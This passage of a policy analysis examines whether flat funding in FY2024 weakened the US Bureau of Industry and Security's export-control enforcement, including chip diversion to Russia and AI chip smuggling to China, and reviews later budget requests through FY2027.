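| Total | 585 | 415 | 533 | $187.9 million | $200.3 million |

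Spending here means money that BIS committed, including sums left over from earlier years. The two staffing columns are not quite comparable, because staff-years measure work over a whole year and filled posts are a count on one date. BIS published a figure for FY2024, 556 staff-years, but it is identical to the bureau's earlier forecast, so it is probably not a measured total.

Some of the people in the newly filled posts already worked for BIS. The bureau had used emergency money for Ukraine to create 57 temporary positions. In FY2023 and FY2024 it moved 56 of these into vacant permanent posts, 26 in Export Enforcement and 30 in Export Administration. The regular budget then had to pay for them.

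Spending on licensing and enforcement together rose by 4 per cent, to $169.1 million. The FY2024 request had estimated that continuing that work with a full staff would cost about $174.5 million. Spending was $5.4 million, or 3 per cent, below that estimate, even after BIS had used its leftover money.

Export Enforcement's budget rose slightly, from $85.778 million in FY2023 to $85.986 million in FY2024. The part that BIS classified as defence-related fell from $58.507 million to $54.708 million, which can look like a cut in enforcement, but the rest grew by $4 million. BIS had changed how it classified the money, and it made a similar shift in Export Administration.

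The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had few agents for its workload. In its FY2026 request, it counted about 150 criminal investigators and 12 officers abroad. It put the average load at 23 cases per field agent in one passage and 26 in another, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. BIS made this comparison while asking for more money, and cases at the larger agencies may be more complex, but it would be hard to explain so large a difference by complexity alone.

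### The Senate investigation

The best-known finding that Congress had underfunded BIS is in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*, which the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published in December 2024. Starting in September 2023, the staff investigated how chips from four US companies (AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments) kept turning up in Russian weapons. They reviewed thousands of pages from the companies and BIS, interviewed current and former officials, and had BIS demonstrate its computer systems. Much of their evidence on funding came from BIS, which had an interest in a larger budget.

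The staff thought BIS was making too few end-use checks. In FY2022 and FY2023, BIS carried out 1,304 checks related to Russia, but only five were in Armenia and none were in Georgia. The four companies' exports to those two countries nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022, and by 2023 their exports to Armenia were almost 12 times the 2021 level. In about a quarter of all its checks, BIS finds a violation or false information, or cannot confirm that the buyer is legitimate, so more checks would probably have found more diversion.

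In June 2024 BIS had 11 export control officers in nine countries and one analyst in Canada. For countries outside their territories, it relied on "Sentinel" teams, pairs of agents who fly in and complete 25 to 30 checks in a week. The teams had no separate budget line, and BIS could visit each country only every two or three years. The Ukraine money paid for extra trips, but BIS could not use it for checks aimed at China. Officials told the subcommittee that they would do significantly more checks if they could hire more officers.

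The computer systems were worse. BIS had built the core ones in 2006 and had only patched them since. Licensing officers could search for just one company at a time, and in some fields a misplaced full stop could make them miss a match. To get a complete answer, several analysts ran overlapping searches, exported the results to spreadsheets and combined them by hand. Agents could not search the text of documents in their own case files. BIS estimated that modern systems would cost $100 million, either at once or over four years.

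These findings are good evidence of a long-standing shortage, but weak evidence about FY2024. The figures on Armenia and Georgia cover the two years before that year. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, had described the same computer problems in November 2022, when BIS staff estimated that they spent 80 per cent of their time looking for data and 20 per cent analysing it. The subcommittee found no improvement by August 2024. The $6.007 million that BIS had requested for data systems in FY2024 would have covered only about 6 per cent of what it thought it needed.

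The subcommittee also understated the budget's growth. Citing a letter from BIS, it described funding for core export controls as essentially flat since 2010 after inflation, and later wrote that BIS had seen "essentially no change in its enforcement budget" over 15 years. The claim about core export controls may be right, since it leaves out the ICTS program and starts earlier than GAO's series. But the claim about enforcement is hard to reconcile with GAO's finding that enforcement positions rose by 44 per cent between FY2013 and FY2024.

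### What enforcement produced

BIS completed 1,509 end-use checks in FY2023 and just over 1,440 in FY2024, a drop of 4 or 5 per cent. Two or three more Sentinel trips would have made up the difference. A tight travel budget could explain the drop, but a change this small could also be chance.

Licence applications fell from 40,765 in FY2022 to 37,943 in FY2023, the first year of the chip controls, so the new rules did not cause a surge in total applications. They may still have made the work harder. GAO pointed out that application counts do not show how long each case takes. BIS had not issued its FY2024 annual report by April 2025, so the usual source for that year's licence volumes and processing times was missing.

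Figures for investigations are harder to compare. For FY2023, BIS reported to GAO a combined 1,846 preventive actions and cases that led to charges. For FY2024, it reported more than 700 detained shipments, over 2,600 seizures and nearly 70 administrative actions. The seizures alone exceed the previous year's total, so BIS probably counted different things in the two years.

Penalties varied far more than staffing. In April 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million. In FY2024 it imposed $6.5 million in civil penalties, and courts imposed nearly $5 million in criminal fines. Kessler (2026), who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. BIS's FY2025 budget was no higher than $191 million, so more money cannot explain that rise. A single large case can account for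 most of a year's total. Large cases also take a long time to build, so some of the 2025 penalties may have come from investigations that began under the previous administration.

Meanwhile, banned AI chips were reaching China. The Senate subcommittee cited *New York Times* reporting from August 2024 that an underground market was supplying the chips and that they were widely available there. More recently, according to Kessler, BIS agents helped obtain an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. If the charges are accurate, one network moved goods worth many times BIS's annual budget. The smuggling shows that enforcement had serious gaps, but not how much of it a larger FY2024 budget would have prevented.

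### How could the refused money have mattered?

The program increases that Congress refused could have affected chip enforcement only indirectly. Rising costs were more likely to have affected it, since BIS could absorb them by leaving posts empty, cutting travel or postponing purchases.

There is some evidence that the flat budget weakened enforcement. BIS ended FY2024 with 19 enforcement posts vacant and little usable money left. In its FY2025 request, it proposed to offset $18.225 million of rising costs with equal cuts elsewhere. These included $5.3 million from computing and telecommunications contracts, more than the $3.5 million it wanted to spend on modernising its systems.

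But the budget may not have caused the vacancies. BIS had more empty posts in FY2023, when it finished the year with over $10 million unspent, so it was evidently slow to hire even when it had money. In FY2024 the vacancies may have helped BIS stay within its budget. GAO did not establish why the posts were empty, or how many were vacant because someone had left.

The flat budget left Export Enforcement short by roughly 21 people at most, or about 9 per cent of the 228 it had at the end of FY2024. This estimate adds the two extra positions in the full request to the 19 vacancies, and assumes that lack of money caused every vacancy. The true figure is probably lower, since any agency has some vacancies. Agents had more than 20 cases each, so even ten extra people would have been useful, but they would not have brought the caseload near the FBI's.

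The delay to data systems may have mattered more for AI chips in particular. In its FY2025 request, BIS asked for $4 million for outside data and analysis, including more than 450 automatic alerts. One would warn analysts when shipments of AI chips to a possible transit country rose sharply. BIS was still seeking this capability more than a year after the first chip rule, and Congress did not increase the bureau's budget for FY2025 either. Better data might also have reduced the time analysts spent combining spreadsheets, which would have had an effect similar to hiring.

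### Was money the main constraint?

Some critics put more of the blame on how BIS used its powers. Kessler told the House committee that under the previous administration BIS had been "rubber-stamping" licences, even for sensitive technology, and that companies treated its weak penalties as a cost of doing business. He had a reason to criticize the previous leadership, since he belonged to the administration that replaced it, but the Senate subcommittee's Democratic staff made similar criticisms of enforcement.

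They found that BIS let chip companies design their own compliance programs and reviewed only four programs at semiconductor-related companies between the start of FY2022 and May 2024. BIS had also never brought a case against a company for ignoring a high probability of a violation, although its regulations treat that as a "knowing" offence. In January 2024 Axelrod said that BIS was about to announce much larger fines, but eleven months later it had announced none.

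GAO found problems in licensing that more money would not necessarily fix. Defense Department officials said BIS had removed conditions agreed between the agencies from seven licences. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five and said those conditions were redundant or did not apply. Officials at other departments also had trouble getting BIS's background reports on foreign buyers, partly because few of them had access to the classified site that held the reports.

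The rules themselves were another limit. No number of agents could have stopped the chip sales that the October 2022 rule still allowed.

The usual reply is that stricter enforcement also requires staff. To prove that a company ignored warning signs, agents have to reconstruct what its employees knew. Reviewing every chip company's compliance program would take far more staff than reviewing four programs. Kessler himself said that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin", and the Senate staff recommended more money as well as tougher use of existing powers.

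The reply is convincing for inspections abroad and for computer systems, where BIS could not do much more without spending more. It is weaker for some other reforms. For example, the Senate staff suggested that BIS require chip companies to pay for independent audits, as the government already requires of money-transfer businesses. That would have cost BIS relatively little. BIS could also have sought larger fines in the cases it was already bringing.

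### What later budgets suggest

Later requests were much larger, which suggests officials thought BIS had needed more than the FY2024 request contained. BIS told GAO that it often cut its staffing requests substantially because of legal spending limits, including the Fiscal Responsibility Act. In 2024 it gave the Senate subcommittee a proposal for about $75 million more a year, plus the one-off $100 million for computer systems. An internal assessment in March 2024 also called for more enforcement and technical staff, but BIS did not show GAO the model behind its numbers.

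| | Requested | Positions requested | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | $222.4 million | 587 | $191 million |
| FY2025 | $223.4 million | 611 | $191 million, of which Trump withheld $20 million |
| FY2026 | $303 million | 830 | $235 million |
| FY2027 | $450 million | 1,077 | Not yet decided |

The FY2025 request was still modest. It would have added seven enforcement positions, and it included $8 million to keep officers in Finland and Taiwan and post more in Central and South America.

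The FY2026 request was the first to ask for a large enforcement force. It included 18 more officers abroad and 193 more special agents. BIS said the additional agents would cut the average caseload to between 6 and 10. The House Appropriations Committee proposed the full $303 million (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025). The Senate committee approved $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025).

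The final FY2026 figure was $235 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*. Most of the $44 million increase went to enforcement. Kessler put the FY2026 enforcement budget at $122 million, about $36 million more than in FY2024, and the number of enforcement positions at 299, up from 247.

For FY2027 the administration asked for $450 million, including $301 million and 669 positions for enforcement. It wanted to increase the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Whether they would depends heavily on the year. BIS calculates that each agent has generated an average of $3.3 million in penalties a year since 2012,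 but FY2024 civil penalties and criminal fines came to less than $80,000 for each of its roughly 150 investigators.

Law firms describe the 1,077 positions in the FY2027 request differently. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* gives 1,077 as the number BIS is seeking, while Easterling (2026), in *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*, describes 1,077 additional posts. The figure is almost certainly a total, because subtracting the 669 enforcement positions leaves 408 for the rest of the bureau, close to the 338 it had in FY2024 plus the 78 or so it would gain under the request.

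These requests are not direct evidence of the FY2024 budget's effects, because by 2026 BIS had new leaders and more work, including many more tariff investigations, and agencies rarely request less than they need. Congress's response is more telling, because lawmakers had rejected much smaller increases two years in a row. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* lists the full $450 million for BIS. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, dated 12 November 2026, would provide $414.2 million, according to the committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

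Neither figure was law in early December 2026. Congress had passed a stopgap that runs until 11 December (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*), so BIS was probably still operating at about the FY2026 rate. It is also unclear how many of the 52 enforcement positions added since FY2024 have been filled, because Kessler's figures are for positions rather than staff. In July 2026 he said that enforcement staff still had more cases and leads than they could handle.
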